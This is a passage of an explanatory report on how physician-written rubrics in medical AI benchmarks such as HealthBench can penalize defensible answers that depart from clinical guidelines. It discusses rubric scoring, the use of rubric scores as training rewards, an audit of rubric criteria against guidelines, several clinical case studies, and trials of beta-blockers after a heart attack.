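# When expert-written rubrics penalize valid answers that depart from the standard of care

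## How a rubric turns professional convention into a score

A rubric is a list of criteria, each worth a stated number of points, that a grader uses to mark an answer. AI developers now use rubrics to mark language models' answers to medical questions. Doctors write the criteria, often for one question at a time. A criterion might require the answer to send the patient to an emergency department, give the right dose, or avoid inventing a test result. The grader, usually another language model, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. Developers use the resulting scores to compare models and, increasingly, to train them.

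Doctors who write rubrics rely on clinical practice guidelines and on the standard of care, which is the care that the profession and the courts expect of a competent clinician in the circumstances. This is the right approach for most questions. But on some questions, a well-informed doctor can depart from the guideline for good reasons. An answer that does so loses points even though neither the answer nor the rubric contains a mistake.

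### How HealthBench scores an answer

Much of this work follows HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, some with laypeople and some with clinicians. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI produced them partly by synthetic generation and partly by having people try to make models fail, and selected them for difficulty. A group of 262 physicians who had practiced in 60 countries wrote the 48,562 distinct criteria, roughly ten per conversation. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that this took eleven months.

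Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, an open-source reimplementation, lists about 33 percent of the criteria under accuracy and 39 percent under completeness, with the rest under communication, context awareness and instruction following. The large share for completeness matters because a completeness criterion is a judgment about what a good doctor would mention, which convention can shape at least as much as it shapes judgments of accuracy.

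*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), which follows OpenAI's protocol, sets out the arithmetic. Each criterion *j* of conversation *i* has a weight *w* between −10 and +10, never zero. The grader reads the conversation, the answer and one criterion, and returns a verdict *z*: 1 if the answer meets the criterion, 0 if it does not. Negative criteria describe bad behavior, so meeting one costs points. The score for the conversation is

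$$s_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\, z_{ij}}{\sum_{j:\, w_{ij}>0} w_{ij}}$$

The denominator is the sum of only the positive weights, which is the most an answer could earn. An answer that meets enough criteria with negative weights can score below zero. The benchmark score is the unweighted mean over all conversations, so a conversation with many criteria counts no more than one with few. Only this mean is clipped to the range 0 to 1, not the individual scores.

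*On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reproduces part of a HealthBench rubric. An emergency physician asks for the latest guidance on cardiac arrest in hospital: how deep to press the chest, how often to give drugs that constrict the blood vessels, when to put in a breathing tube. The rubric has ten criteria, among them these four, here in paraphrase:

| Criterion | Points |
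|---|---|
| States that compression depth stays at 5–6 cm, unchanged in the 2023 update | +10 |
| Says that vasopressin should no longer take the place of epinephrine, but that doctors may consider giving the two together (Class 2b) | +8 |
| Claims that doctors should use vasopressin alone instead of epinephrine | −6 |
| Fails to mention waveform capnography as the standard check on the breathing tube | −4 |

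Epinephrine, or adrenaline, is the standard drug in cardiac arrest. Vasopressin is a hormone that, like epinephrine, constricts blood vessels. Capnography measures exhaled carbon dioxide to show whether the breathing tube is in the windpipe.

Suppose these four lines were the whole rubric, with a maximum score of 18. An answer that gets the compression depth right, mentions capnography and advises against vasopressin altogether earns 10/18, or 0.56, because it doesn't allow that vasopressin may be considered as an addition. If it also leaves out capnography, it earns 6/18, or 0.33. An answer that misses both positive lines and triggers both negative ones gets −10/18. In the full rubric, the vasopressin line would weigh less but work the same way.

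The grader awards the points for each line in full or not at all, so an answer that satisfies only one of the vasopressin line's two parts gets no points from a strict grader. *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, relaxes this slightly by using three-level scales for four of its 23 criteria. In HealthBench, the grader is asked only to compare the answer with the line, not to judge whether the line is good medicine.

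OpenAI used its model GPT-4.1 as the grader, while Inspect Evals uses the smaller gpt-4o-mini by default. With gpt-4o-mini as the grader, gpt-3.5-turbo scored 0.22, compared with the 0.16 OpenAI had reported, so the choice of grader somewhat affects the score. Human graders would not settle every case either, because physicians disagreed in 22.5 percent of the grading cases, according to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026).

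### From score to reward

In reinforcement learning, a model, called the policy, produces answers that are each scored with a number called the reward, and training makes answers with high rewards more likely. A computer can often check answers in mathematics or programming, but much of medicine has no such check. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (July 2025) used rubrics instead. They had GPT-4o write rubrics of 7 to 20 items for about 20,000 medical prompts, working from reference answers. During training, the policy generated 16 answers to each prompt and a second model graded them. In one version, the reward was the weighted share of rubric items that the answer met. In another, which did better, the grader read the whole rubric and gave a single overall mark. A rubric score used as the reward in training is called a rubric reward.

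The better version beat training on a grader's 1-to-10 score alone by up to 31 percent, in relative terms, on HealthBench. In a separate test, Gunjal and colleagues trained on HealthBench's own physician-written rubrics and reached 34.8 percent on held-out conversations, against 35.9 percent with machine-written rubrics based on reference answers. So criteria that physicians wrote to evaluate models can be used unchanged to train them. Some training rubrics make the source of their standard explicit. One criterion in *Health-SCORE*, a later set of rubric rewards, requires the answer to be "according to the latest clinical guidelines".

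### Guidelines and their grades

A clinical practice guideline is a set of recommendations on one area of care, published by a professional society or a public body. In *Position*, Kaul and Khurshid (2026) argue that medical AI should learn from treatment outcomes instead of texts and opinions. They write that guidelines typically take years to produce, sometimes run to hundreds of pages, and usually include decision trees for treatment. They stress that guidelines are not binding. Following one may protect a doctor in a malpractice suit, but departing from one is not in itself malpractice.

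Guideline panels commonly grade a recommendation twice, once for its strength and once for the quality of the evidence. The American Heart Association (2025) grades strength by class. Class 1 means the benefit far exceeds the risk, and the panel writes "is recommended". Class 2a is moderate ("is reasonable"). Class 2b is weak ("may be considered") and also covers treatments whose usefulness is uncertain. Class 3 is for treatments the panel advises against because they bring no benefit or do harm. Levels of evidence run from A, which usually means high-quality evidence from more than one randomized trial, down to expert consensus.

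A recommendation of any class can rest on evidence of any level. Of the association's 760 recommendations on resuscitation in 2025, 233 are Class 1, the strongest class, but only 11 of the 760 rest on Level A evidence, the highest level. At least 222 of the Class 1 recommendations therefore rest on weaker evidence. This is understandable because trials in cardiac arrest are hard to run, but it means that a practice can be strongly recommended without being proven.

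Many other bodies use a system called GRADE. It has four levels of certainty and two strengths of recommendation, strong and conditional, according to *ENGINE*, a paper on guideline-making. The *European society for organ transplantation clinical practice guideline on prevention and treatment* of chronic lung allograft dysfunction, a complication of lung transplants, says that all or almost all informed people would follow a strong recommendation. Most would follow a conditional one, but "a substantial number would not". The *Joint Clinical Practice Guideline on Benzodiazepine Tapering* says of its own conditional recommendations that the correct action may differ with the patient's values.

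Rubrics tend to leave out these grades. The vasopressin criterion comes from a Class 2b recommendation, the weakest kind in favor of a treatment, but it is worth eight points out of a possible ten. The points reflect how much the physician wanted to see the item in the answer, not the class of the recommendation. *GAPS* (2025), a rival benchmark, criticizes HealthBench in general for using criteria that people write and weight by hand, without a formal link to the hierarchy of medical evidence.

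### Why a careful author follows them anyway

A doctor sees how a patient fared on one treatment, but not how the same patient would have fared on another. Kaul and Khurshid point out that this limits what any clinician can learn about treatment from experience alone. Guideline panels have more evidence to work from. The advice on vasopressors began with a systematic review, according to *Vasopressors in adult cardiac arrest* from the International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation, and one of the committee's task forces then weighed the results. According to the American Heart Association's *Part 2* (2025), the association's writing groups draft, review and approve each of its recommendations and assign the grades.

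Following the consensus also protects patients from the odd opinions of individual doctors. Kaul and Khurshid note that a majority view usually has a lower average error than the average single clinician. A version of this is provable for numerical estimates, because the average squared error of the individuals equals the squared error of their mean plus the variance of their estimates. Suppose three doctors put the benefit of a drug at 2, 4 and 9 percentage points, and the truth is 4. Their squared errors are 4, 0 and 25, which average 9.7. The mean of their estimates is 5, with a squared error of only 1. The other 8.7 is the variance, which averaging removes. A patient who gets one of these doctors at random therefore does worse, on average, than a patient who gets the consensus. However, averaging cannot remove an error that all the doctors share, and a rubric that required an answer of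 5 would penalize the doctor who correctly said 4.

If criteria come from published recommendations, two authors should also arrive at similar rubrics, and a developer who doubts a grade can look up its basis. *GAPS* generates its rubrics automatically from guidelines for this reason. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) goes further with a Chinese benchmark of 1,536 items and 6,411 criteria. Seven of its fourteen clinicians wrote the open-ended rubrics, three checked the evidence, two ruled on disputed lines and two set the scope. Every criterion that makes a medical claim is tied to a particular passage in a particular version of a source, drawn from a collection of about 40,000 documents. The wording also matches the certainty of the source, keeping "suggestive of" distinct from "diagnostic of". When a guideline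 changes, the maintainers can in principle find every line that depends on it, though Zhao and colleagues have not yet tried this across successive editions.

### Convention criteria and erroneous criteria

Some criteria are erroneous, meaning they were already wrong by the guidance and evidence available when they were written. For example, a rubric written at the end of 2025 might give points for recommending routine calcium in cardiac arrest. The American Heart Association's *Part 9*, the adult life support chapter of its October 2025 guidelines, advises against this because routine calcium had not improved survival and there were signs of possible harm. The rubric's author should have known this, and the criterion should be corrected.

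A convention criterion states current guidance or consensus correctly but treats one defensible course as the only acceptable one. The HealthBench line on vasopressin is an example. The 2023 recommendation, reprinted by the emergency medicine site emDocs, was that vasopressin alone, or vasopressin and a steroid in combination with epinephrine, "may be considered" but offers no advantage as a substitute for epinephrine. The line reports this fairly well. But "may be considered" makes vasopressin optional, and the Class 2b label indicated that it might have no benefit. An answer that advised against vasopressin for those reasons would have been reasonable but would have lost the eight points.

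In October 2025 the heart association moved vasopressin to Class 3, no benefit, citing several reviews that found no difference in survival when it was added to epinephrine. The HealthBench line is now out of date, but it wasn't an error, since it matched the guidance in force when HealthBench appeared. An audit that looks only for mistakes would catch the calcium line but, before October 2025, would have passed the vasopressin line.

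### Four defensible departures

Panels take years to convene and write guidelines, so practicing doctors have to reconcile the text with newer evidence as it arrives, and an answer can reasonably do the same. Kaul and Khurshid describe a real case from the Mayo Clinic in which OpenEvidence, a question-answering service for doctors, relied on 2018 guidelines built around a widely available proxy measurement. It did not use newer guidelines or the more precise laboratory results in the patient's record. An answer that used them would have had good reason to depart from the 2018 text.

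Experts can also keep disagreeing after reading the same studies. One example in resuscitation is double sequential defibrillation, in which two defibrillators shock the heart in quick succession. In an editor's note to Patel's summary of the 2025 guidelines on the site JournalFeed, Clay Smith rejects the heart association's view that the technique "has not been established". Smith cites data showing that 27 percent of patients survived with good brain function, compared with 11 percent under usual care, or one more such survivor for every seven patients treated. One editor's objection doesn't establish a lasting dispute between experts, but a rubric that copied the association's position would mark Smith's answer as a failure even though it rests on outcome data that colleagues would have to address.

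Sometimes an answer loses credit because it follows good guidance from another country or year. When the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues requires a supporting source, that source is most often a Chinese guideline or consensus statement, and they acknowledge that answers relying on equivalent international guidance may not have received credit. An answer from early 2025 that allowed for vasopressin alongside epinephrine matched the American guidance at the time, but a grader using a rubric based on the October edition would mark it wrong.

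The last kind of departure comes from the particulars of one patient. Kaul and Khurshid discuss the published case of an 87-year-old woman with a weakening heart, swollen ankles, low potassium and trouble keeping up with her pills. OpenEvidence gave what it called a guideline-directed plan, with more of the diuretic furosemide for the swelling and two further kinds of drug for the heart. Her physician noticed that another of her drugs, diltiazem, was probably causing the swelling, and that the furosemide prescribed for the swelling was lowering her potassium. The physician replaced the diltiazem, cut the furosemide, switched a twice-daily pill to a once-daily form and added no other drugs. Guidelines seldom cover cases in which one drug treats the side effect of another, because the solution is to undo an earlier decision. A criterion that required more furosemide could fairly reflect the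 guideline for heart failure with swelling, but it would penalize the physician's better plan.

### The test of validity

Most answers that contradict a guideline are probably wrong. In this report, a valid non-consensus answer is one that departs from guidance or majority opinion but that informed experts could defend on the evidence available when it was given. It doesn't have to be vindicated later, and later vindication alone wouldn't make it valid. The 87-year-old did well on her physician's plan, but the plan was defensible before its outcome was known because the side effects of her drugs were already known.

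Another case from Kaul and Khurshid shows why the timing matters. A 28-year-old woman had been in hospital nine times in a year with unexplained inflammation of the pancreas. She carried one altered copy of CFTR, the gene behind cystic fibrosis, but had not been diagnosed with that disease. Her doctors tried ivacaftor, a drug that acts on the CFTR protein, and the attacks stopped. Kaul and Khurshid turned the case into a multiple-choice question on how useful the drug would be for her, with "effective, with low certainty" as the right answer. When they had Google's Gemini check the options against the official drug label, as some benchmark makers do, it accepted "ineffective" as correct.

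By the test, "effective, with low certainty" was a valid answer before she took the first dose, but "effective, with high certainty" was not, even though it later proved correct. Kaul and Khurshid found that Gemini chose the right option once they also gave it the published report of the case, and they conclude that the label was at fault, not the model's reasoning. That result is weak evidence that the answer was valid, since the report contains the outcome. The answer was defensible because of older, weaker evidence that ties perhaps 30 to 40 percent of unexplained pancreatitis to changes in the CFTR gene.

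## HealthBench Professional: criteria that follow guidelines more closely than doctors do

Individual cases can show that a rubric faithful to the guidelines sometimes penalizes a good answer, but not how closely real rubrics follow guidelines. Kaul and Khurshid tried to measure that on HealthBench Professional, which Hicks and colleagues published in 2026. Seven of its sixteen authors had also worked on the original HealthBench.

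HealthBench Professional is newer and smaller than HealthBench. Medical professionals began all 525 of its conversations, whereas HealthBench also includes conversations begun by laypeople. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, without using data on patient outcomes. The rubrics contain 1,135 criteria in all, or about two per conversation compared with roughly ten in HealthBench, so each criterion decides more of the score. If a conversation has two criteria of equal weight, an answer that misses one because it departs from the guideline loses half its marks.

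*InclusionMed* (2026), a suite of tests for healthcare AI that includes HealthBench Professional, reports the scores on a scale of 0 to 100, adjusted for length because the length of an answer can influence automated graders. The adjustment is sensible, but it may lower the scores of answers that cover both the guideline and a defensible alternative. A model can meet a convention criterion by giving the guideline's course first and the alternative second, but the answer is then longer. If the adjustment counts against long answers, the model loses some of the credit it gained for including the guideline's course.

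### Tracing the criteria to their sources

In principle, clinicians can offer more than the guidelines because they have read them and also treated patients. Kaul and Khurshid suspected that experts given an abstract grading task rely on the guidelines and leave out much of that experience. Some earlier evaluations of medical AI had encouraged this by asking clinicians which answer "better reflects the current consensus of the scientific and clinical community".

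To test the suspicion, Kaul and Khurshid classified all 1,135 criteria. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, identified 150 with no medical content, such as those about formatting or about asking the user for more context, and they checked these by hand. For each of the other 985, the model searched for a passage in a guideline or similar authority to quote in support.

| Result of the search | Criteria | Share of the 985 |
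|---|---|---|
| A passage supports the criterion | 881 | 89.4% |
| The guideline does not cover the point | 67 | 6.8% |
| The guideline contradicts the criterion | 28 | 2.8% |
| The guideline notes a lack of evidence or consensus | 9 | 0.9% |

Kaul and Khurshid inspected the results and presumed that at most 3 percent of the classifications were wrong, so they claim support for about 86 percent of the clinical criteria rather than 89 percent.

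Gemini did most of this work, which is a reason for caution, especially because a model searching for support will probably err toward finding it. But it would take many errors to change the result substantially. Gemini would have to have been wrong about 290 of the 881 supported criteria, about a third, for the share to fall to 60 percent.

A model that follows the guideline loses points on the 28 contradicted criteria, which is the reverse of the usual problem. Some of these criteria may be errors, and others may rest on newer evidence or another country's guidance, but the count doesn't separate them. The nine criteria that concern an acknowledged gap in the guideline are also ambiguous. A criterion that rewards an answer for mentioning the gap would be harmless, but one that takes a side would penalize disagreement on a question the panel could not decide.

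*GAPS* criticizes HealthBench for having no formal link to the medical evidence, which leaves it unclear whether its "correct" answers match what guidelines support. In the audit, the answers that HealthBench Professional treats as correct mostly did match guidelines, even though physicians wrote the rubrics case by case.

### How often doctors follow guidelines

Kaul and Khurshid compare their 86 percent with guideline concordance, the share of decisions that match what a guideline recommends. Large studies have found concordance of around 55 to 60 percent in practice. If doctors follow guidelines in little more than half their decisions but write them into more than eight out of ten criteria, the rubrics may be missing something that doctors know from practice. Kaul and Khurshid grant that outdated training and lack of knowledge probably explain some of the low concordance, and they conclude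 only that what clinicians put into a benchmark may differ from what they do.

The lower end of the range comes from McGlynn, Asch and colleagues (2003), in *The Quality of Health Care Delivered to Adults in the United States*. They telephoned adults in 12 American metropolitan areas, obtained medical records for 6,712 of them, and compared the records with 439 indicators of good care for 30 conditions and prevention. The patients had received 54.9 percent of the recommended care.

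Most of the shortfall came from omitted care. In the study, 46.3 percent of participants missed recommended care, while 11.3 percent received care that was potentially harmful and not recommended. Only 24 percent of people with diabetes had three or more tests of their long-term blood sugar in two years. Patients got just 18.3 percent of the recommended counseling and education, such as advice to stop smoking. These omissions seem unlikely to reflect good clinical judgment. A doctor who doesn't tell a smoker to quit usually doesn't think the advice is useless, and would include it if asked to write a rubric.

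McGlynn and colleagues called the deficits a serious threat to public health. Earl Steinberg wrote in a commentary accompanying the study that the quality of American care was "considerably lower than it should be," according to California Healthline's *About 55% of U.S. Patients Receive Recommended Care, Rand Study Finds*. Poor record-keeping accounts for part of the measured deficits. Charts showed a flu vaccination for only 15 percent of elderly participants, although 85 percent said they had received one. McGlynn and colleagues used such interview answers to correct some scores, and estimated that another method of collecting data might have raised the results by up to 10 percentage points.

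A more basic difficulty is that the 86 percent and the 55 percent measure different things. To draw up the 439 indicators, staff physicians at RAND, a research institute, reviewed national guidelines and the medical literature. Four panels of nine experts then rated each proposed indicator for validity from 1 to 9, and RAND kept only those with a median of 7 or higher. If someone audited these indicators as Kaul and Khurshid audited HealthBench Professional, they would presumably find guideline support for a large majority, since the staff had consulted guidelines to write them. The 54.9 percent is how often patients received the care the indicators called for, and busy people nearly always follow guidelines less closely than a written standard does. The matching figure for HealthBench Professional would be how often working doctors' decisions satisfy the criteria in cases like the 525, which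 the audit didn't measure.

Still, some of the departures in the study may not have harmed patients. McGlynn and colleagues counted it as a deficit that only 45 percent of heart attack patients received beta-blockers, but later trials have cast doubt on that standard for some patients.

### Doctors as patients

Kaul and Khurshid cite *A Taste of Their Own Medicine* (Finkelstein, Persson and colleagues, 2022) to suggest that some departures are deliberate. They say it found that physicians may follow guidelines less when treating their own relatives, perhaps because of a more personal approach. The study is actually about doctors and their families as patients, and its Swedish records show who bought which drug but not who prescribed it.

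Finkelstein and colleagues studied 63 government guidelines on medication and nearly 5.9 million people to whom at least one applied. They compared doctors and people whose partner, parent or child was a doctor with people of similar age, income and education who had no doctor in the family. Those without a doctor in the family followed the guidelines 54.4 percent of the time, compared with 50.6 percent for the other group, a gap of 3.8 percentage points. The gap was 8.4 points for doctors themselves and 1.8 points for their relatives.

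Some of the pattern seems to reflect expert knowledge. In pregnancy, the gap was 2.3 points for drugs that women should take only when clearly needed, but 1.2 points for drugs they should not take at all. People with access to expertise seem to have been more willing to disregard the weaker warning. Among guidelines for the elderly and for particular diagnoses, the gap was about the same for well supported advice (3.4 points) as for poorly supported advice (3.7 points), and the small difference could be due to chance.

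The gap was widest, at 5.2 points, for guidelines on antibiotics. Under these guidelines, patients start with a narrow-spectrum drug to protect public health, even where a broader one might suit the individual. A doctor who takes the broader drug anyway may be well informed and may even benefit, but an AI system that recommended it to everyone would be giving worse advice, and a rubric should penalize it.

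Finkelstein and colleagues say it is unclear what their findings imply about how people should act. They note that better-informed people may benefit from departing from guidelines, but they also cite three studies in which practitioners' departures from prescribing guidelines led to worse outcomes for patients. Even if every extra departure by the doctors and their families was wise, those departures amount to a few percentage points, while the difference that Kaul and Khurshid want to explain is around thirty.

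### What a supporting passage leaves open

The 86 percent figure is still good evidence that physicians, writing criteria case by case, largely reproduce what guidelines contain. But a criterion that a guideline supports can be fair. If a guideline gives the right dose of a drug and every informed doctor agrees, a rubric should require that dose. A criterion does harm only when it rules out a defensible alternative, and the audit did not look for alternatives.

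Before October 2025, a search like Gemini's would have found support for two lines in the HealthBench rubric on cardiac arrest, one on the depth of chest compressions and one on vasopressin. But only the vasopressin line penalized an answer that a competent doctor could have defended.

Sometimes a guideline also supports the alternative. In the Mayo Clinic case, OpenEvidence based its answer on LDL cholesterol, the amount of cholesterol carried by certain particles in the blood. The patient's record also included his level of apolipoprotein B, which reflects the number of harmful particles. Kaul and Khurshid point out that the 2018 American guideline centers on LDL cholesterol, while a 2021 Canadian guideline gives apolipoprotein B equal standing. A criterion that required LDL cholesterol and one that required apolipoprotein B would therefore both count as supported.

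To find the convention criteria, someone would have to check, for each of the 881 supported lines, whether an informed colleague could defend an answer that fails it. It would be useful to start with the lines that rest on weak or conditional recommendations, because they are the most likely to exclude a reasonable answer. The 67 lines that the guideline doesn't address would need the same check, since a physician can write professional habit into a rubric without a guideline behind it.

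### The 87-year-old and her diuretic

The 87-year-old with swollen ankles was in a prescribing cascade, in which a doctor mistakes a drug's side effect for a new illness and prescribes a second drug to treat it. Her diltiazem, a calcium channel blocker, led to a prescription for furosemide, which led to another for potassium chloride to replace the potassium that furosemide made her lose.

OpenEvidence suggested doubling the furosemide dose, to 80 milligrams a day or more. The plan that worked reduced the dose and replaced diltiazem with losartan. Kaul and Khurshid credit that plan to the patient's physician, but the original case report, *Optimizing Medications in Patients with Cardiovascular Disease* by Ha, Meyer and colleagues, credits a team that included a clinical pharmacist and a cardiologist.

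Kaul and Khurshid blame the AI's mistake on its reliance on guidelines, but their claim that guidelines don't address prescribing cascades is too strong. The American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) describes these cascades in its guidance, gives calcium channel blockers as an example, and advises stopping the drug that causes the problem if a suitable alternative exists.

A second AI answer to the same question weakens the argument further. ChatGPT for Clinicians, an OpenAI product, cited a database of official drug labels and recommended stopping or tapering diltiazem because drugs of its type can worsen heart failure in a patient whose heart pumps weakly. Ha and colleagues report that the team acted for much the same reason, judging that diltiazem was no longer appropriate because the patient's heart failure had progressed, and also because of the swelling. ChatGPT for Clinicians missed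 the cascade and didn't suggest cutting the furosemide, as Kaul and Khurshid observe, but it warned against aggressive increases in an 87-year-old with an unsteady gait and low potassium. So a system that works from official documents can reach the central step of the successful plan, and OpenEvidence went wrong partly because it applied the available guidance badly.

The case is still a good test of rubrics. A rubric might have one criterion for stopping diltiazem and another for increasing furosemide to treat the swelling, and Gemini could probably have found a supporting passage for each. The team's plan would earn the points for diltiazem but lose those for furosemide, even though the team reduced furosemide because it had dealt with diltiazem. A broader criterion would handle this better. One in *Health-SCORE* requires the answer to "identify contraindication risk, and if appropriate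 recommend alternative treatment". The team's plan meets this criterion even if the rubric's author didn't foresee the plan, but the grader then has to judge whether the alternative is good medicine.

No one can be sure that diltiazem caused the swelling. According to the Alberta Medical Association's *new diagnosis or adverse effect*, 10.7 percent of patients on calcium channel blockers develop swelling, compared with 3.2 percent of those in control groups. On those figures, the drugs cause about seven in ten cases among the people who take them. But diltiazem causes swelling less often than some other drugs in the class, and heart failure can cause it too. The team also changed several things at once, so the woman may have improved because she stopped diltiazem, because losartan suited her heart better, or because the simpler schedule helped her take her pills.

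Rochon, Austin and colleagues (2023), in *Association of a Calcium Channel Blocker and Diuretic Prescribing Cascade*, studied this sequence of drugs in the health records of older people in Ontario with high blood pressure. They noted that nobody knew how prescribing cascades affected patients across a whole population. A guideline panel would need population-level evidence to say more about these cascades, and one patient's recovery can't supply it.

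### The woman with pancreatitis

In the ivacaftor case, Gemini treated the drug's lack of approval for the woman's condition as proof that it would not work. But a label sets out the uses for which a manufacturer may market a drug, and it doesn't settle whether the drug works for other uses. Doctors also prescribe drugs off-label, and in some fields this makes up 30 to 80 percent of prescribing, according to Kaul and Khurshid. Ivacaftor's label covers people with cystic fibrosis who have certain mutations. The woman had declined tests that might have shown whether she had the disease, and she carried a variant that the label didn't list.

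Two existing benchmarks, RxQA and TreatmentPC, use labels to generate and check their questions. Kaul and Khurshid wrote a question based on the published case and ran it through RxQA's two automated checks. In the first, a model judges whether the proposed answer is right, and in the second, whether the remaining options are wrong. The wrong answer "ineffective" passed both checks with an old version of Gemini and with two recent ones. This shows that the checks can pass a wrong answer, but it doesn't show how many wrong answers either benchmark contains. Pharmacists also review RxQA's questions and might have caught this one.

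Gemini changed its answer once it had the case report, so Kaul and Khurshid tested whether it would now endorse ivacaftor for anyone. They invented a 42-year-old heavy drinker with pancreatitis and a normal CFTR gene, and attached the same report. Gemini correctly answered that the drug would be ineffective for him, which suggests it could distinguish the two patients once it had something besides the drug's label to reason from.

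The report is weak evidence about the drug. A complete recovery after nine hospital admissions in a year is striking, but bouts of pancreatitis can also stop on their own, and doctors are less likely to write up an unlikely treatment that failed. Other reports give mixed support. *The effect of CFTR modulators on a cystic fibrosis patient* (Johns and Rowe, 2019) describes recurrent pancreatitis that responded to ivacaftor, but the patient did have cystic fibrosis. *Resolution of recurrent pancreatitis and nutritional recovery with CFTR modulator therapy* (Jose, 2026) describes a closer case, a 19-year-old with a single CFTR mutation and borderline test results whose pancreatitis resolved over 19 months on a combination that includes ivacaftor. Jose still calls the role of these drugs in such patients "not well defined". *Pancreatitis in A Patient with Cystic Fibrosis Taking Ivacaftor* (Petrocheilou,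 Kaditis and Loukou, 2020) reports an adolescent who developed pancreatitis while on the drug. Pancreatitis is rare in people with cystic fibrosis whose pancreas no longer works properly, but this patient's pancreas had partly recovered.

"Effective, with low certainty" seems about right. A rubric would be unfair if it accepted only "ineffective" or if it penalized a doctor for declining to prescribe the drug. Case reports can make an unusual answer defensible, but they very rarely show that the usual one is wrong. A doctor can get stronger evidence for a single patient by switching the patient between drug and placebo in random order and comparing the periods. Someone with nine attacks a year might have been a reasonable candidate for such a trial.

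Kaul and Khurshid anticipate the complaint that their cases are borderline. They reply that they carry an unusually heavy burden of proof, because they need cases where both the official document and the model's training missed substantial published evidence. That is a fair defense of using the cases to show that the method can fail. It also means that they picked cases whose outcomes they already knew, so we can't use the two women's recoveries to estimate how often a guideline-based answer does worse than the alternative.

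### Grading answers against outcomes

Kaul and Khurshid propose using patient outcomes as the ground truth about treatments. Developers would train models more on longitudinal records, such as hospital data and insurance claims that follow the same people over time, and test them by having them predict the results of completed randomized trials. Clinicians would still judge qualities such as empathy and ethics, on which people are the final authority.

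A test question might describe a trial's patients and the two treatments compared, then ask how much the death rates differed. If 10 percent died on the old treatment and 8 percent on the new one, a model would score well by predicting a difference of two percentage points, whatever the guidelines recommended, and would get no credit for reciting the recommendation. Where no trial exists, researchers can imitate one by searching patient records for people who would have qualified. They then compare those who received the treatment with those who did not, adjusting for other differences between the groups.

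Few evaluations work like this. Kaul and Khurshid examined 789 published evaluations of language models that at least nominally concerned treatment, again using Gemini to classify them and checking the results by hand. In 702 of them, or 89 percent, the standard of correctness was a guideline or human opinion. They found 180 that focused on treatment and could be reused by other researchers as benchmarks. Sixteen of those used real outcomes, all from observational data rather than randomized trials.

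Weisenthal (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, arguing that imitation alone isn't enough for a model to solve the problem of choosing a treatment. There is also some direct evidence that care can score better without improving outcomes. UCSF's *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* describes a randomized trial in Kenyan primary care clinics in which an AI system improved the diagnoses and treatment plans that clinicians documented, which would have raised their scores on a rubric, but had no effect on how often treatment failed.

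Kaul and Khurshid respond to several practical problems with the proposal. On privacy, they note that developers already train models on sensitive patient data, and that researchers can study treatment effects in groups without exposing individuals. They concede that most databases of medical records are not ready for large-scale training, and they expect the shift to take years. Trials also have flaws, such as too few participants, dropouts and entry rules that exclude typical patients. Kaul and Khurshid argue that these flaws are visible in a trial's design, so a model can learn to adjust for the resulting bias.

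They also answer the objection that any medical AI fit for use has to conform to guidelines and consensus. They argue that medical evidence is full of uncertainty and that AI should help resolve it instead of passing it on. That is a worthy aim for research, but hospitals still need a standard to hold systems to in the meantime.

Outcome data also wouldn't help with much of a rubric. Many criteria concern what to ask, what to mention and when to refer a patient, and trials seldom test these individually. Trials also mostly report averages, whereas the 87-year-old's treatment depended on her particular combination of drugs. Kaul and Khurshid acknowledge that drawing conclusions about individuals from trial data requires stronger assumptions. Another risk, which they call leakage, is that the published result was in a model's training data, so the model only has to reproduce it. Grading against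 outcomes would help most with questions where large trials have reported results but guideline panels have not yet responded.

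## Beta-blockers after a heart attack: trials that run ahead of guidelines

Large trials have now tested whether heart attack survivors still need beta-blockers, but the American and European heart attack guidelines do not yet reflect most of the results. A rubric author who follows the American guideline today will require the drug for nearly every survivor. If the patient's heart still pumps normally, that requirement penalizes an answer that omits the drug, even though some of the trials' investigators would defend the omission.

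### How the drug became routine

Beta-blockers weaken the effect of adrenaline and related hormones on the heart, so it beats more slowly and less forcefully. Its muscle then needs less oxygen, and the coronary arteries have longer to fill between beats. *Bêtabloquants et infarctus du myocarde* (FZores, 2025) explains that these effects should protect a damaged heart against oxygen shortage and dangerous rhythms.

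In the early 1980s, trials of two beta-blockers, timolol and propranolol, found fewer deaths and fewer repeat heart attacks among survivors who took them. A 1999 meta-analysis of 82 randomized trials with more than 50,000 patients estimated that beta-blockers reduced deaths by 23 percent over two years. Guidelines later recommended them for life to every survivor without a strict reason to avoid them, according to Cosentino, Cutore and colleagues (2026), in *Beta-Blocker Therapy After Acute Myocardial Infarction*. French medical students learned the standard prescription by the acronym BASIC, in which the B stands for *bêtabloquant*.

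Lifelong beta-blocker treatment went beyond the evidence from the start. Rossello, Barrabés and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effect of beta blockers in acute and chronic coronary syndromes* that the old trials rarely followed patients for more than a year on average. The trials also mixed patients whose hearts still worked well with patients whose hearts were failing, so an average benefit could hide a large benefit in patients with failing hearts and little in the rest.

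Care has also changed since then. Doctors now reopen the blocked artery (reperfusion) within hours, usually by threading in a balloon and a stent. Patients also take statins and stronger drugs against clotting. Kristensen, Rossello and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Beta-Blockers after Myocardial Infarction with Normal Ejection Fraction* that this might matter because patients whose hearts still pump normally have probably had smaller heart attacks with less scarring. That makes them less prone to the fatal rhythms that beta-blockers help prevent.

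American guidelines of the 1990s already recognized that reperfusion could affect the benefit of beta-blockers, according to lecture slides from OHSU (2026), a medical university in Oregon. FZores notes that the 1999 meta-analysis raised the same doubt. But for about 25 years, no one ran a trial large enough to settle the question.

### What the guidelines say

Current advice depends on the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber, the left ventricle, pushes out with each beat. If the ventricle holds 120 milliliters when full and pumps out 70, the ejection fraction is 58 percent. Cardiologists usually call 50 percent or more preserved, 40 percent or less reduced, and anything in between mildly reduced.

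Hardly anyone disputes beta-blockers for patients with a reduced ejection fraction. The disagreement concerns everyone else, who make up the large majority of survivors.

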